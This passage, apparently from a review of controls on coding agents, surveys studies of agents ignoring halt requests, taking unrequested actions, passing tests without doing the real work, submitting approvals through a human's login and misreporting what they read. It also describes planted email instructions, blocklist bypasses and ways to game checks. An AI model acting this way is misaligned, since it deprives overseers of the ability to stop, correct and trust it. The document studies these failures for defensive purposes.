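The old versions of these projects predate rules files for agents, so a language model wrote one for each project from its contributor guides, linter settings and test configurations. ContextCov generated checks from those files, and the same checks later determined which patches complied. Of the three agents, only ContextCov's had received error messages from these checks while it worked. The 88.3 percent therefore shows mainly that an agent can satisfy a check when it receives the check's error messages.

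The checks were also sometimes wrong. People reviewed 384 of the violations the checks reported in existing code and agreed with 82.81 percent of them, so about one in six was a false alarm. The rate of missed violations is unknown.

The ranking changed when the model that had acted as critic in the second condition reviewed the final patches from all three. It found no fault with 30.1 percent of ContextCov's patches, 29.2 percent of those written with the rules file alone, and 50.3 percent of those it had criticised during development. Each correction method thus did best on the measure its agent had used to correct its work.

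The results give the same figures for the criticised patches under ContextCov's checks and under the critic's review: 151 clean patches (50.3 percent) and an average of 1.01 violations per patch. This may be a coincidence, but if both columns report the critic's verdicts, the 50.3 percent isn't comparable with the 67.0 and 88.3 percent, and the claim that criticism made compliance worse loses its support.

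The benchmark's own tests are a fairer measure because ContextCov had no part in them. Its agent fixed 172 bugs, compared with 159 with the rules file alone (*p* = 0.031, uncorrected for three comparisons). This is weak evidence of an improvement, but it gives little reason to think the checks made the agent worse at fixing bugs. A stronger test of compliance would use rules that maintainers wrote and a separate set of checks for grading.

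### Asking an agent to stop

Translating written rules into enforced checks would be unnecessary if agents reliably did as they were asked. Munirathinam (2026) tested this in *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?* with the Recuse Signal, a notice that a server shows to anyone who connects. It states that automated agents may not use the server and asks them to disconnect. The agents had working credentials and the harmless task of reporting the free disk space.

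GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5 withdrew in all 20 of their runs, GPT-4o in 15, and Gemini 2.5 Flash in 11. A fifth model, Llama-3.3-70B, mostly failed to engage with the task. In a smaller test, GPT-4o went ahead, perhaps correctly, in four of five runs when told in its prompt that the owner had authorised the check.

Stopping an agent in the middle of a task was harder. Two OpenAI models kept working after a request to halt in all 40 runs. In half of those runs, the request arrived as a message in the conversation, and the agents mentioned it every time but still finished the job. Gemini stopped in 16 of 20 runs on the same set-up.

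Munirathinam then changed the harness so that it searched each tool result for the halt message and ended the agent's loop when it found one. This stopped the agent in all 120 runs across six models, whereas the same models stopped on their own in 28 of 120. The perfect score follows from the design, as it did for Dhuri's gate, which blocked every listed request that reached it. The more informative results are that none of 60 ordinary runs triggered the interceptor, and that without it agents took 195 further actions after the message. The interceptor can't stop an agent that runs outside the modified harness.

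Most of these models are old, so the rates may be out of date. The differences between models matter more to a company, because if it switches agents, the new one may not follow a rule that the old one always followed.

Purely advisory notices were the least effective. In 100 runs where the server only warned the agent, no agent passed the warning on to its operator. ActPlane's messages had much more effect, perhaps because they include the next step, such as running the tests first. Zheng and colleagues found that after a detected violation, the agent returned to compliance 97.7 percent of the time when it received such a message, but only 31.4 percent of the time when it received a bare refusal. But compliant work went wrong in 18 cases with the explanations and in one case without them, possibly because agents believed explanations that came from faulty rules.

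### What a locked-down environment costs

Enforcement can also stop an agent from doing legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this with Boundary-Bench, which adds security restrictions to an existing benchmark of 89 command-line tasks. They tested 12 pairs of a model and a harness, three times per task, at three policy levels:

- **Control.** The agent has administrator rights, an open network and files it can change freely.
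- **Non-root.** The agent runs as an ordinary user, and nothing else changes.
- **High.** The agent also has to use a proxy that admits 205 domains, can write only to a few folders, and cannot regain privileges.

Nobody told the agents about the restrictions, so they discovered them through errors such as "403 Forbidden".

Under the strictest policy, every pair's success rate fell, by 7.1 to 18.3 percentage points, and its mean cost per task rose, by 16.0 to 167.3 percent. A small change in one measure could accompany a large change in the other.

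| Model and harness | Fall in success | Rise in cost |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 in Grok Build | 7.1 points | 167.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna in Codex | 18.0 points | 16.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 18.3 points | 21.4% |

Seven of the tasks became impossible by design because they required something the policy forbids, so the agent is not at fault for failing them. On the other 82 tasks, success fell by 2.4 to 13.5 points.

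The average success rate on the 82 tasks was 72.5 percent with no restrictions, 66.9 percent for an ordinary user and 65.1 percent under the strictest policy. Most of the drop appeared when the agent lost administrator rights, before the allowlist was added. The order of the steps affects this split, because a task that already fails without those rights isn't counted again if the allowlist would also block it. Still, a company whose agents already run as ordinary users may find that an allowlist lowers their success rate by less than the overall drop suggests.

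The extra failures came mostly from agents that ran out of time or submitted wrong solutions, and very few came from agents that gave up early. Davidovich and colleagues ran two tasks 100 times each under the strictest policy, and the median cost roughly tripled. This was almost always because the agent built a workaround, such as compiling tools from source or finding substitute data. An invoice agent that couldn't download a spreadsheet library might write its own, and the engineer would have several hundred more lines to review.

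The drop in agents' success was fairly predictable. On the 50 tasks where the benchmark's reference solution still worked under the strictest policy, success barely changed, from 73.8 to 71.8 percent. On 32 others, where the reference solution failed but a different one worked, success fell from 70.3 to 54.5 percent. Before deploying an agent, the billing company could similarly run its existing build and tests inside the planned sandbox to see what breaks.

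Davidovich and colleagues deliberately left out the domains that individual tasks needed. A company would normally add the accountants' server and its own package source to the list, so it might lose less. The results come from one benchmark with three attempts per task, and they don't measure how much security the restrictions added.

### When requirements accumulate

Rules can make a task harder even without a sandbox. Dente, Satriani and Papotti (2026), in *Constraint decay*, asked agents to build the same web service repeatedly, keeping the required behaviour the same but adding rules about its structure. At first the agent only had to use a given web framework. Further rules specified how to divide the code into layers, which database to use, and which library to access it with.

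Eight combinations of model and harness did reasonably well on the loosest version, but the share of behavioural test conditions they met was on average 30 percentage points lower on the strictest. The decline wasn't perfectly steady, as MiniMax-M2.5 improved slightly when the first structural rules were added, and GPT-5.2 did better with all the rules than with most of them.

The checks themselves caused little of the decline. Dente and colleagues scored a run zero if it broke a structural rule, but removing that penalty only reduced the average drop from 30 to 28 points. The agents mostly built the structure they were asked for but got the behaviour wrong. Of the failures classified for one model, about 71 percent came from faulty program logic and 1 percent from constraint violations.

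Part of this may be because some rules make the task itself harder. Requiring the PostgreSQL database lowered the score most, by 19.3 points, and a program that talks to a database has more ways to fail than one that keeps its data in memory. The choice of library for accessing the database made almost no difference. Added rules therefore don't all lower the score by the same amount, and newer models may do better. But the finding is a reason to drop structural rules that nobody needs, and to test behaviour separately from structure, since the invoice export could satisfy every rule about layers, types and queries and still leave out the refunds.

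### A written policy against fixed gates

*Mechanical Enforcement for LLM Governance* (de la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González, 2026) directly compares a written policy with mechanical enforcement in banking. Llama 3.1 70B had to approve, approve with conditions, escalate, defer or decline each of 300 artificial cases, such as fraud alerts and credit applications, and give reasons.

In one arrangement the model received the bank's policy as a prompt, and in the other a program also applied fixed gates. For example, it declined any case with a risk score above 0.9 and a sanctions flag, and deferred any case whose file was less than 15 percent complete. The program also rejected arguments that were too short or repetitive, kept the list of possible decisions out of the model's control, and fixed a random seed before scoring.

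De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González were most interested in empty deferrals, which postpone a decision without giving a human reviewer anything to act on. A typical one is a statement that a complex case needs further review. The share of empty deferrals fell from 27.3 to 7.4 percent with the gates. The Matthews correlation, which is 1 when every decision is right and about 0 when decisions are no better than chance, rose from 0.43 to 0.88.

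The first result is weaker than it looks, because deferrals written by a gate automatically received full marks for using a template that states the threshold and what would resolve the case. About 41 percent of the deferrals that the model still wrote itself were empty, so its own explanations had not improved, and the gates helped by taking decisions away from it. Deferrals were also rare under the written policy, where the 27.3 percent rate of empty ones would fit three out of eleven. The difference between the arrangements was not statistically significant (adjusted *p* = 0.162).

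The rise in correct decisions is statistically solid, but a formula set the correct answers from the same risk scores, flags and completeness levels that the gates read. This gives the gates an advantage they might not have with real cases, where the right decision can depend on information that no field records. The study also used only one model.

Another condition removed information from the case files. Empty deferrals were still significantly less common with the gates (8.8 percent) than under the written policy (45.3 percent), but the Matthews correlation with the gates dropped to 0.285. Some of that drop may come from the scoring, since the answers were set before the information was removed and deferring an incomplete case could count as an error. Even so, a manager who monitored only the quality of deferrals would have missed the drop.

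### Goodhart's law

If a check requires a parameter named `total` to have the type `Money`, an agent that wrote `total: float` can pass by changing the type or by renaming the parameter `sum_due`. The check measures a proxy, something easier to observe than what the company cares about. Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is that a measure stops being a good measure when people make it a target.

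A simple model shows the mildest form of the problem:

*M* = *V* + *E*

*M* is the measure, *V* is the value the company wants, and *E* is everything else that affects the measure. Choosing the work with the highest *M* favours high *E* as well as high *V*. If *V* and *E* are independent and normally distributed around zero with equal variance, on average only half of an unusually high score comes from *V*. De la Chica Rodríguez and Martí-González class empty deferrals as an example of this selection effect. But an agent that produces the work can also raise *E* directly, which can raise *M* without raising *V*.

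Empty text can pass the study's own checks. One gate requires each argument to contain at least ten tokens (words or parts of words) with enough variety among them. "Further careful review seems advisable given several relevant outstanding considerations here" would pass. The study also scores deferrals using a checklist of words and lengths. One published example of an empty deferral scores 0.25 for specificity, just below the limit of 0.3. Adding the word "specifically" would raise the score to 0.35, and the deferral would no longer count as empty. The study doesn't report that the model did this, and the prompt gave the model no obvious reason to.

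Test coverage, the share of a program's lines that run during its tests, has the same weakness. Suppose the server requires 90 percent coverage for the invoice export. The agent could write this:

```python
def test_export():
    export_invoices("2026-09")
```

The test may run nearly every line, but it checks nothing about the result. It fails only if the export crashes.

Teams can respond by measuring something harder to fake. Mutation testing would expose this test, because the test would still pass if someone deleted the line that subtracts refunds. Hidden tests also help, as does a second check that blocks the easiest way of passing the first, like Wynter's check for deleted files. The company could also have a person review changes with low coverage, instead of requiring high coverage to merge. That gives the agent less reason to inflate the number, but it takes a reviewer's time.

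Checks on a proxy can also reject good work. In Boundary-Bench, one task asked for a version of the database program SQLite with a coverage tool built in. Under the strictest policy, agents installed it in a folder where they could write, but the benchmark's check accepted only a system folder and failed every attempt. Davidovich and colleagues changed the check to accept either location and kept its other conditions. The success rate on that task rose from zero to 80.6 percent, with no change in what the agents had built.

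## Why checks cannot detect intent that was never stated

A check can let through work that the company would reject even when nobody is gaming it. Suppose the invoice agent finishes the monthly export and adds one more step, which sends each customer's full name and address to an analytics service. The company already uses that service to count visits to its website, so the service's host is on the allowlist. The four mechanical controls then return these results:

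| Control | What it reads | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Egress proxy | The host name | Allowed, because the host is on the list |
| Type check | The declared types | Passed, because every amount is `Money` |
| SQL lint rule | The syntax tree | Passed, because no query joins strings |
| Branch protection | Test results and approvals | Merged, because the tests passed and a colleague approved |

All four results are correct. But the export breaks the fifth rule, "Do not expose customer data needlessly", because a service that counts website visits does not need anyone's address.

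### The engineer's wish and the agent's purpose

"Unstated intent" here can mean the engineer's intent or the agent's. The engineer wanted the analytics service to receive nothing about named customers but didn't write that down, perhaps because it never occurred to her that an invoice export would contact the service at all. The agent may have added the call so that she would have a map of customers by region, copied it from another part of the code, or followed an instruction that an attacker had planted in a library's documentation.

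The two call for different remedies. Once somebody asks the engineer what she wants, she can write it down as a rule, such as "send no customer fields to the analytics host." A program can check that rule if it can read the fields, and the rule applies whatever the agent's purpose was.

The agent's purpose is harder to establish, because any reason the agent gives is a self-report. Many rules don't depend on purpose, which matters mainly when the same action is right for one reason and wrong for another. For example, an agent might look up a customer's address to correct an invoice, or because a planted instruction told it to.

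### Two purposes, one record

A short argument shows why no check can detect either kind of intent if it leaves no trace in the data the check reads. Let an episode *e* include everything relevant: what the engineer wanted, why the agent acted and what it did. Let *rec*(*e*) be the part of the episode that the check *C* can read. Then:

*rec*(*e*₁) = *rec*(*e*₂) ⟹ *C*(*rec*(*e*₁)) = *C*(*rec*(*e*₂))

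If the engineer would accept *e*₁ and reject *e*₂, the check is wrong about one of them. In the address lookup, the two episodes differ in the agent's purpose, and episodes can also differ in what the principal wants. Two companies might have identical billing code and allowlists, but only one has hired the analytics service to study sales by region and told its customers so. The same transfer, with the same code and traffic, is proper at that company and improper at the other.

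The argument also limits how accurate a check can be. Suppose the engineer would reject a fraction *q* of the episodes that share a given record. A check that allows them all is wrong in *q* of the cases, and one that refuses them all is wrong in 1 − *q*. No check that reads only this record can have an expected error rate on these episodes below the smaller of *q* and 1 − *q*. If one episode in a hundred is improper, the most accurate check allows them all, so it is right 99 percent of the time but catches none of the improper transfers.

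More data can help, but it has to come from something other than the agent's own explanation. If the agent had opened a web page with a planted instruction just before the lookup, the harness log might show that, and a check that reads the log could treat the two lookups differently.

Some systems ignore the explanation on purpose. Fatmi (2026), in *Faramesh*, describes a program that authorises an agent's actions just before they take effect. It first converts each proposal to a standard form, so that a request to "deploy" a payments service and a request to "release" it become the same action. It then computes

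𝓑(*A*, *P*, *S*) ∈ {permit, defer, deny}

where *A* is the action in standard form, *P* the policy and *S* the state of the system, such as the amount spent so far. The conversion discards the agent's written justification and its chain of thought. In Fatmi's tests, varied outputs that reduced to the same action always received the same decision.

Discarding the reasons makes sense for security. If a good reason could get a refused action allowed, a compromised agent would supply one. But the program then can't distinguish cases that differ only in their reasons.

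In Fatmi's email example, an agent may send a customer a transaction notice, or send a bulk mailing, through identical calls to the same email interface. If the calls really are identical, the standard form can't distinguish them, because Faramesh computes it from the call. Fatmi describes this as a problem for systems without the standard form, but acknowledges elsewhere that if a proposal leaves its intent unclear, no later step can recover the missing meaning.

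### Missing information or undecidability?

Fatmi states that Faramesh does not guarantee that an agent's intent is correct. Fatmi also writes that, in systems without an authorisation step like Faramesh's, at least one property they should guarantee is "undecidable from observable state alone". When applied to intent, "undecidable" describes a different problem from Turing's, although the word suggests a similar result.

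In Turing's halting problem, a program and its input determine whether the program finishes, but no single method can work this out in every case. With the addresses, the record of the transfer doesn't determine whether the engineer would accept it, so even a machine that could solve the halting problem couldn't work out her answer from that record. If someone recorded her answer, though, a program could look it up. "Underdetermined", which Fatmi also uses in the email example, is therefore the more accurate word.

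Rice's theorem applies to questions about how code behaves. For these, engineers can accept some false alarms, restrict the language, or use a better analyser, which may settle more cases. But a better analyser doesn't help when the information is missing, so somebody has to record more or ask the engineer.

### What a monitor can enforce in principle

Some rules are beyond a monitor even when somebody has stated them precisely. In 2000 the computer scientist Fred Schneider analysed monitors that watch a program step by step and stop it when the next step would break a rule. Such a monitor has only the steps so far to go on. Schneider showed that it can enforce a rule only if every violation appears at a definite point in a single run:

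a run breaks the rule ⟹ some finite beginning of the run already breaks it, whatever happens next

A program breaks the rule "Never contact an unlisted host" at a definite moment, but "Every export that starts eventually finishes" has no such moment because an unfinished export might still finish later. A 6 a.m. deadline would give the export rule a definite moment of violation, but a monitor that can only stop the program still couldn't produce the missing file.

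Other rules concern several runs at once. Michael Clarkson and Schneider later named these hyperproperties. An example is a rule that the accountants' file must reveal nothing about customers' telephone numbers. A file with no telephone column could still encode the numbers in the order of its rows, so the rule has to compare runs:

for all runs *s* and *t*: if their inputs differ only in telephone numbers, then file(*s*) = file(*t*)

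One file can't show whether the export follows this rule, because an export that breaks the rule could produce the same file. The engineer can run the export twice on test data, changing only the telephone numbers, and compare the files. If nothing else varies between the runs, a difference between the files proves a violation, but identical files show only that these particular numbers didn't affect the output. A monitor on the real export can't make this comparison because it has only one run.

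*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) proposes a similar comparison for language models as a research direction. Researchers would remove or alter part of a model's input and measure how its actions change, to find out which data influenced those actions.

The fifth rule's word "needlessly" also requires a comparison. Sending an address was needless if the analytics service could have done its job without it, so judging the transfer means comparing it with one that didn't take place.

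### Harm made of permitted steps

A series of actions can do harm even if the agent has permission for each of them. *AgenticOS* (Zhao, Zhang et al., 2026) describes an agent that is allowed to read an internal data source, summarise it with a model and write a report. By chaining the three, it can leak sensitive information without breaking the rules of any one interface. *Contextual Agent Security* (Tsai and Bagdasarian, 2025) gives a simpler example, in which sending one email is harmless but flooding someone's inbox is not.

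In the billing service, the agent might be allowed to read the customer table, save summaries in a shared folder, and attach files from that folder to support tickets. If an outside contractor can read the tickets, the three steps together give the contractor the customers' addresses.

One response is to write rules about the history of actions, as FORGE and ActPlane do when they require a scan or a test after the latest edit. This works for sequences that somebody has foreseen. Tsai and Bagdasarian, whose own system checks each action separately, explain that histories are harder because a rule has to cover many possible sequences of unlimited length and may depend on earlier events, as in "reply only if the sender asked for a response".

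An agent with 20 permitted actions can combine them in 20⁵, or 3.2 million, sequences of five steps. Nobody can review that many, so the engineer has to describe a pattern instead. A rule such as "Nothing derived from the customer table may leave the company" would stop the leak to the contractor, but it would also stop the invoice export. If she exempts the export, she still has to decide which data the exemption covers.

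Permitted steps can also be a problem when nobody asked for them. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (Rashidi, 2026) reviews 39 papers. One of them measured how often agents given harmless tasks take actions that are authorised but not requested, using 500 scenarios and about 7,500 runs. In Claude Code, the rate was 0.0 percent when the prompt stated what the agent was authorised to do, and 17.1 percent when the researchers removed that statement.

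A permission check would not block these actions, because the agent was allowed to take them. Rashidi suggests that the agent was responding to the sentence about scope rather than working out the limits from the task. If so, engineers have a good reason to include such a sentence, though it is still only an advisory rule.

### The gap between requirements and intent

Writing down more of what the company wants would narrow the problem. Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, argue that nobody can in general certify that the writing is complete. They describe software development as a loop in which an agent revises a program *P* until an evaluator *E*, such as a test suite, accepts it:

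*E*(*P*, *R*, *M*) = pass

*R* is the written requirements, and *M* is a set of assumptions about the environment where the program will run. But the people responsible care about whether the program does what they want, *I*, in the real world, *W*. Krentsel and colleagues call the difference between *R* and *I* the requirement gap, and the difference between *M* and *W* the model gap.

Krentsel and colleagues' main example is a key-value store, a simple database that saves a value under a name and returns it on request. An agent told to make one faster achieved a sixfold speedup and passed every correctness test, but its program didn't store the values. The benchmark used predictable values, so the program regenerated them when needed. Nobody had written down that a store must keep what its users put in it, and Krentsel and colleagues admit they hadn't thought to either.

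A mathematical proof wouldn't have prevented this. It could show that the program meets *R* in every situation that *M* allows, but not that *R* matches what anyone wanted.

The requirement gap has four sources, all of which could occur in the invoice export:

- **Omission.** Nobody wrote that the analytics service must not receive addresses.
- **Ambiguity.** "The previous month" might mean a calendar month or the last thirty days.
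- **Conflict.** The accountants ask for complete records, and the fifth rule asks for as little customer data as possible.
- **Change.** The accountants start to need a column that they had no use for last year.

To certify that the gap is closed, someone would have to show that, in every relevant situation, *R* permits exactly the behaviour the responsible people would accept. Krentsel and colleagues consider two ways to show this and reject both.

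The direct way to state intent is to record a judgement for every situation. This fails for three reasons. People can often judge a particular case more easily than they can state the rule behind it. They also discover what they want by seeing results. For example, a manager may not realise that refunds need human approval until an agent pays out its first four-figure one. Finally, a list of every relevant situation would amount to a complete description of the relevant world, so writing it would also require closing the model gap.

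The alternative is to replace the people with a predictor of their judgements. A predictor trained on past judgements could match all of them and still be wrong about a new case. A predictor specified by hand would have to reproduce how people use tacit knowledge and change their minds, which Krentsel and colleagues call an open challenge.

The objection to a trained predictor is stronger than the objection to a hand-written one. Many different predictors fit the same record of past judgements, so the indistinguishability argument applies. The objection to a hand-written predictor rests mainly on the fact that nobody knows how to build one, which doesn't prove that it is impossible. The conclusion is also limited to open and changing systems. In a narrower case, a rule that one file contains six named columns might match exactly what the engineer wants this month. The argument also doesn't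 imply that the gap between the checks and the engineer's intent is large, only that nobody can certify that there is no gap.

If the engineer had no view about sending addresses to the analytics service until she saw them on its dashboard, no check, colleague or agent could have detected her wish at the time of the merge, because she didn't have one yet. This goes further than the indistinguishability argument, which applies only if she wanted something that the record left out.

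METR has tried to measure how often code that passes its tests still falls short. In a small 2025 study, an agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the projects' own tests on 38 percent of 18 real tasks, but METR judged none of the changes it reviewed ready to merge. In 2026, METR asked maintainers to review changes that several agents had written and that had passed the SWE-bench Verified benchmark's tests, and estimated that maintainers would reject about half of them. Some objections concerned formatting or faulty behaviour that a linter or a better test could have caught, so these figures don't measure unstated intent alone. The agents also had no chance to respond to the reviewers, as a human contributor would, and newer models may do better.

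### Policies written for each task

A single allowlist for every job will be too broad for some of them. Tsai and Bagdasarian's system, Conseca, writes a new policy for each request. A language model reads the request and background information that the developer trusts, such as the user's name and a list of email addresses. It then writes rules for which actions the agent may take, with a reason for each. Ordinary code enforces the rules. The model that writes the rules never reads incoming emails, so an instruction planted in an email can't change the policy.

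In shortened form, the request was "respond to any urgent work emails", and the policy let the agent send messages from the user to company addresses if the subject contained "urgent". It forbade deleting anything.

Tsai and Bagdasarian tested Conseca on 20 office tasks, running each task five times. They also planted an email that asked for all messages about urgent security vulnerabilities to be forwarded to a certain address. With no policy, the agent forwarded such messages even when the user had only asked it to sort the mail. With Conseca, it could forward them only when the user had asked it to carry out the tasks in urgent emails.

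| Policy | Tasks completed, out of 20 | Refused inappropriate actions |
|---|---|---|
| None | 14.0 | No |
| Fixed, permits everything but deletion | 12.2 | No |
| Fixed, forbids all changes | 0.0 | Yes |
| Conseca | 12.0 | Yes |

The test used 20 invented tasks, one planted email and a model from 2024, so it shows that the idea can work but doesn't measure how often it will. Still, the idea suits the invoice export well because it makes better use of what the engineer did state. A policy for "send the month's invoices to the accountants" would probably list only the accountants' server, and so would stop the transfer to the analytics service.

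The model still has to guess the rest. Tsai and Bagdasarian describe two fundamental limits. A policy is only as good as the model's understanding of the user's preferences, social norms and the actions the task requires. And because the model isn't allowed to read untrusted text, it can't predict actions that depend on that text, as in "carry out the tasks requested in my manager's email". The rule about urgent mail shows how a guess can go wrong. It would refuse a reply with the subject "Server down", but allow an email containing the whole customer table if the subject included "urgent" and the recipient worked at the company.

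According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem*, a reliable translation from language to policy would require the text and the formal policy to agree on every decision in every state the system can reach. No program can check this with certainty, because the text is ambiguous. Someone also has to define terms that the text leaves undefined, such as which data is sensitive. According to the paper, existing systems typically leave the translation to a language model and don't validate the result.

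Even a perfect translation would only make the policy match the text, so the gap between the text and what the engineer wanted would remain. If *N* is "Do not expose customer data needlessly", a policy that agrees with *N* in every state contains no more information about the analytics service than *N* does.

### Declared purposes

Zhao and colleagues propose an operating system in which an agent has to declare what it will do before it starts. The declaration, called a manifest, lists the data it will read, where it will send results, and which steps need a person's confirmation. The system then builds only the functions that the manifest calls for. An agent that declared no network access has no function for opening a connection. A manifest for the invoice export might contain:

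```
read:     invoices for the previous month
send:     number, date and amount to upload.accountants.example
confirm:  any change to this list
```

This would stop the transfer to the analytics service because the list leaves the service out, not because the system detects the agent's goal. In the design that Zhao and colleagues call "intent-oriented", "intent" means a list of declared operations. They write that the component that carries out external actions does not infer the agent's true intent. If the manifest allowed addresses to go to the analytics service, the system would send them whatever the purpose.

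The design also depends on who writes the manifest. Zhao and colleagues describe the agent as submitting it, but in their security analysis they assume that manifests come from a trusted source. Both can be true if a person or a fixed company policy approves what the agent submits. Without that approval, the agent would be setting its own permissions through a self-report.

Some designs add a classifier to handle words like "sensitive". *Agent Operating Systems (AOS)* (Sharma and Shah, 2026) acknowledges that strict enforcement then applies only to the classifier's verdict, which may be wrong.

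A system can also pause and ask a person. Faramesh's "defer" verdict holds an action until, for example, someone approves it. Faramesh then records the approval and evaluates the action again. Asking is a good way to get missing information, but the policy has to specify which actions to defer. Few people would think to include transfers to a host the company has already approved. Deferring every action would avoid that problem but lead to constant questions, and Tsai and Bagdasarian note that people who get too many confirmation requests tend to grant too much.

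### Leaving it to the agent

Developers can also train or prompt the agent to consider the company's rules itself. The agent has an advantage over a check because it has read the request, the code and the conversation, and may have picked up hints of what the engineer wants that no check would detect. It might notice that addresses are an odd thing to send to a service that counts visits, and ask her about it. Her answer would make her intent explicit.

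Some evidence suggests that asking helps. Rashidi reports a study in which agents took substantially fewer unrequested actions in OpenHands, which asks before it continues, than in more permissive products such as Claude Code, Codex CLI and Gemini CLI.

However, an agent will ask only if it recognises that there is something to ask about. The agent in the example had the fifth rule in its rules file and sent the addresses anyway, so it may have judged that the transfer was not needless. Relying on its judgement makes the rule advisory again. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* adds that a model may behave differently from one run to the next, and that an attacker can change its behaviour through what the model reads.

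The paper recommends letting models reason about what an instruction means while independent software authorises the actions. A company could apply this by letting the agent hold back an action or ask about it, but not override a control's refusal. Poor judgement could then delay the export but not widen what the controls allow. However, the addresses would still go out if the agent saw no reason to ask.

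### When the author of the policy is wrong

With Conseca, AgenticOS and rules about histories, whoever writes or approves the policy must still answer the hard question of what it should require. Rashidi found that every enforcement mechanism in the review assumes an honest policy author, and that none deals with mistakes in the policy itself.

Someone can write a check honestly and still get it wrong. Whoever put the analytics host on the allowlist was thinking of website visits and had no reason to expect an invoice export to use the same list. One of the papers in Rashidi's review gives an idea of how common such mistakes are. Researchers collected 1,709 lists of forbidden commands from GitHub, used a language model to look for ways around them, and ran the results to see if they worked. Depending on the type of bypass, between 69.0 and 98.6 percent of the lists were vulnerable. The people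 who wrote those lists presumably wanted to prevent an effect, such as deleting files, but listed only some of the commands that cause it. The figures don't carry over to allowlists, and they show that a bypass exists, not that an agent has used it.

A company can look for such mistakes by testing a draft policy on past actions. Faramesh makes this possible by recording each action with the policy version and system state at the time. A program can then work out what a new policy would have decided, without repeating the action. When Fatmi tested a stricter policy this way, it refused some actions that the old policy had permitted.

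The engineer could draft the rule "send no customer fields to the analytics host", run it against the last three months of transfers, and read every case where the verdict changes. If the draft would have refused a transfer she considers proper, she has found a mistake before the rule blocks any work. The method works only for details the log contains, so a log of host names can't test a rule about columns. It also can't test the rule on cases that haven't come up yet.

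For those cases Krentsel and colleagues propose a second loop around the first, in which people use evidence from the running system to correct the requirements, the assumptions or the tests. If somebody notices addresses on the analytics dashboard, the engineer can add the missing rule and a control can apply it to every later export, but the analytics service will already have the first month's addresses.

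## How auditors and regulators weigh tests against statements

Financial auditors face the engineer's problem on a larger scale. A company's managers know the most about its accounts but want them to look good, so an auditor has to decide how much to rely on what they say. Auditing standards contain detailed guidance on this, and security assessors have similar guidance. Most of it carries over to controls on a coding agent.

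### Interviewing, examining and testing

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a catalogue of security controls and a companion document, SP 800-53A, on how to assess them. According to NIST (2022), the assessment procedures are used to verify that controls are implemented, meet their stated objectives and achieve the desired outcomes.

Assessors have three methods. They can interview people to find out how something operates, examine documents and settings, or test a control by running it under specified conditions and comparing what it does with what it should do. These descriptions follow The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-53A Rev. 5 53A-C-TEST*, part of a compliance publisher's guide to the document, and its companion entries on examining and interviewing. For the egress proxy in the invoice example, the methods might produce this evidence:

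| Evidence | Method | What it shows |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's message, "I sent data only to approved hosts" | Interview | What the agent reports about its own traffic |
| The file that lists the approved hosts | Examine | What somebody meant the proxy to allow |
| An attempt to reach an unlisted host from the agent's sandbox | Test | Whether the proxy refused that connection at that moment |

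NIST intends interviews for people, so the first row is an analogy. The engineer's own answer would also belong in that row, since she may honestly believe that the sandbox is on. The settings file can also mislead, because it would look the same if a missing component had left Claude Code's sandbox off.

The engineer should try the unlisted host from the agent's own environment, since traffic from her laptop may take a different route. She should also try an approved host, because a broken proxy that refuses everything would pass the first test.

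### How auditors rank evidence

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the standards for audits of US public companies, ranks its methods. PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a company's internal controls, has this order, from the least evidence to the most:

inquiry < observation < inspection of documents < re-performance

Auditors can never conclude from inquiry, which means asking, that a control is effective without other evidence. Re-performance means independently carrying out the control again on past cases to determine what it should have done. For the merge rule, an auditor could use the server's records to check whether each merge had a valid approval and a passing test run. A live test sends a new case through the control to show what it does now.

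PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the standard on audit evidence, gives most of the reasons for the ranking. Evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is more reliable than evidence obtained indirectly. Observation covers only the time when the auditor is watching, and people may work differently when watched. When a company supplies its own records, the auditor has to test their accuracy and completeness, or the controls over both. A harness log needs the same testing before anyone relies on it.

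Auditors also collect written statements from managers, known as management representations. Managers sign a letter confirming, for example, that they have handed over all the financial records and disclosed any fraud they know of. Under AS 2805, part of the PCAOB's *Auditing Standards of the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board*, an auditor who cannot carry out a necessary procedure on a material matter must qualify the opinion or decline to give one, even if management has supplied a statement on that matter. The PCAOB's *AU Section 333, Management Representations*, an earlier version of the standard, describes such statements as "not a substitute" for audit procedures.

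The letter still matters, and if management refuses to sign it, the auditor usually declines to give an opinion or withdraws. In an example from the earlier version, a company plans to close a line of business and little other evidence of the plan exists, so the auditor obtains a written statement of management's intent. Intent often leaves no record, so auditors face the same limit as mechanical checks, and they deal with it by asking. But a named executive signs the letter and, unlike an agent, can suffer consequences if it is false.

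If other evidence contradicts a representation, the auditor has to investigate and reconsider how far to trust management on other matters. An engineer who finds that an agent claimed to have read files it never opened has the same reason to doubt the rest of its message.

Auditors don't always follow these rules. *The Auditor's Responsibility for Fraud Detection*, by staff of the SEC, the US securities regulator, reports that PCAOB inspections have found auditors who responded to fraud risks only by making inquiries.

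### Existing, staying on and working

Suppose an auditor asks the billing company to show that all code merged between July and September had passed tests and been approved by a second person. This request raises three questions, and branch protection could do well on the first but badly on the other two.

| Question | Evidence | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Does the control exist? | The branch settings on 30 September, and an attempt to merge a change with failing tests | The rule is on, and the server refuses the merge |
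| Was it on throughout the quarter? | The log of changes to the settings, and a recomputation for every merge | An administrator switched it off for two hours in August, and four changes went in without approval |
| Did it achieve its purpose? | Evidence of who used the approving account and what they judged | An agent submitted some of the approvals through an engineer's login |

The findings are invented, but Manji's records from Bashi AI contain both kinds of failure.

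A sample of merges could easily miss the gap in August. If the team merged 200 changes in the quarter and the auditor picks 25 at random, the probability that none of the four is among them is

(175 × 174 × 173 × 172) / (200 × 199 × 198 × 197) ≈ 0.58

The auditor would more likely than not see a clean sample. But a program can check all 200 items, and the PCAOB suggests examining every item instead of a sample in some circumstances, including when the check can be automated.

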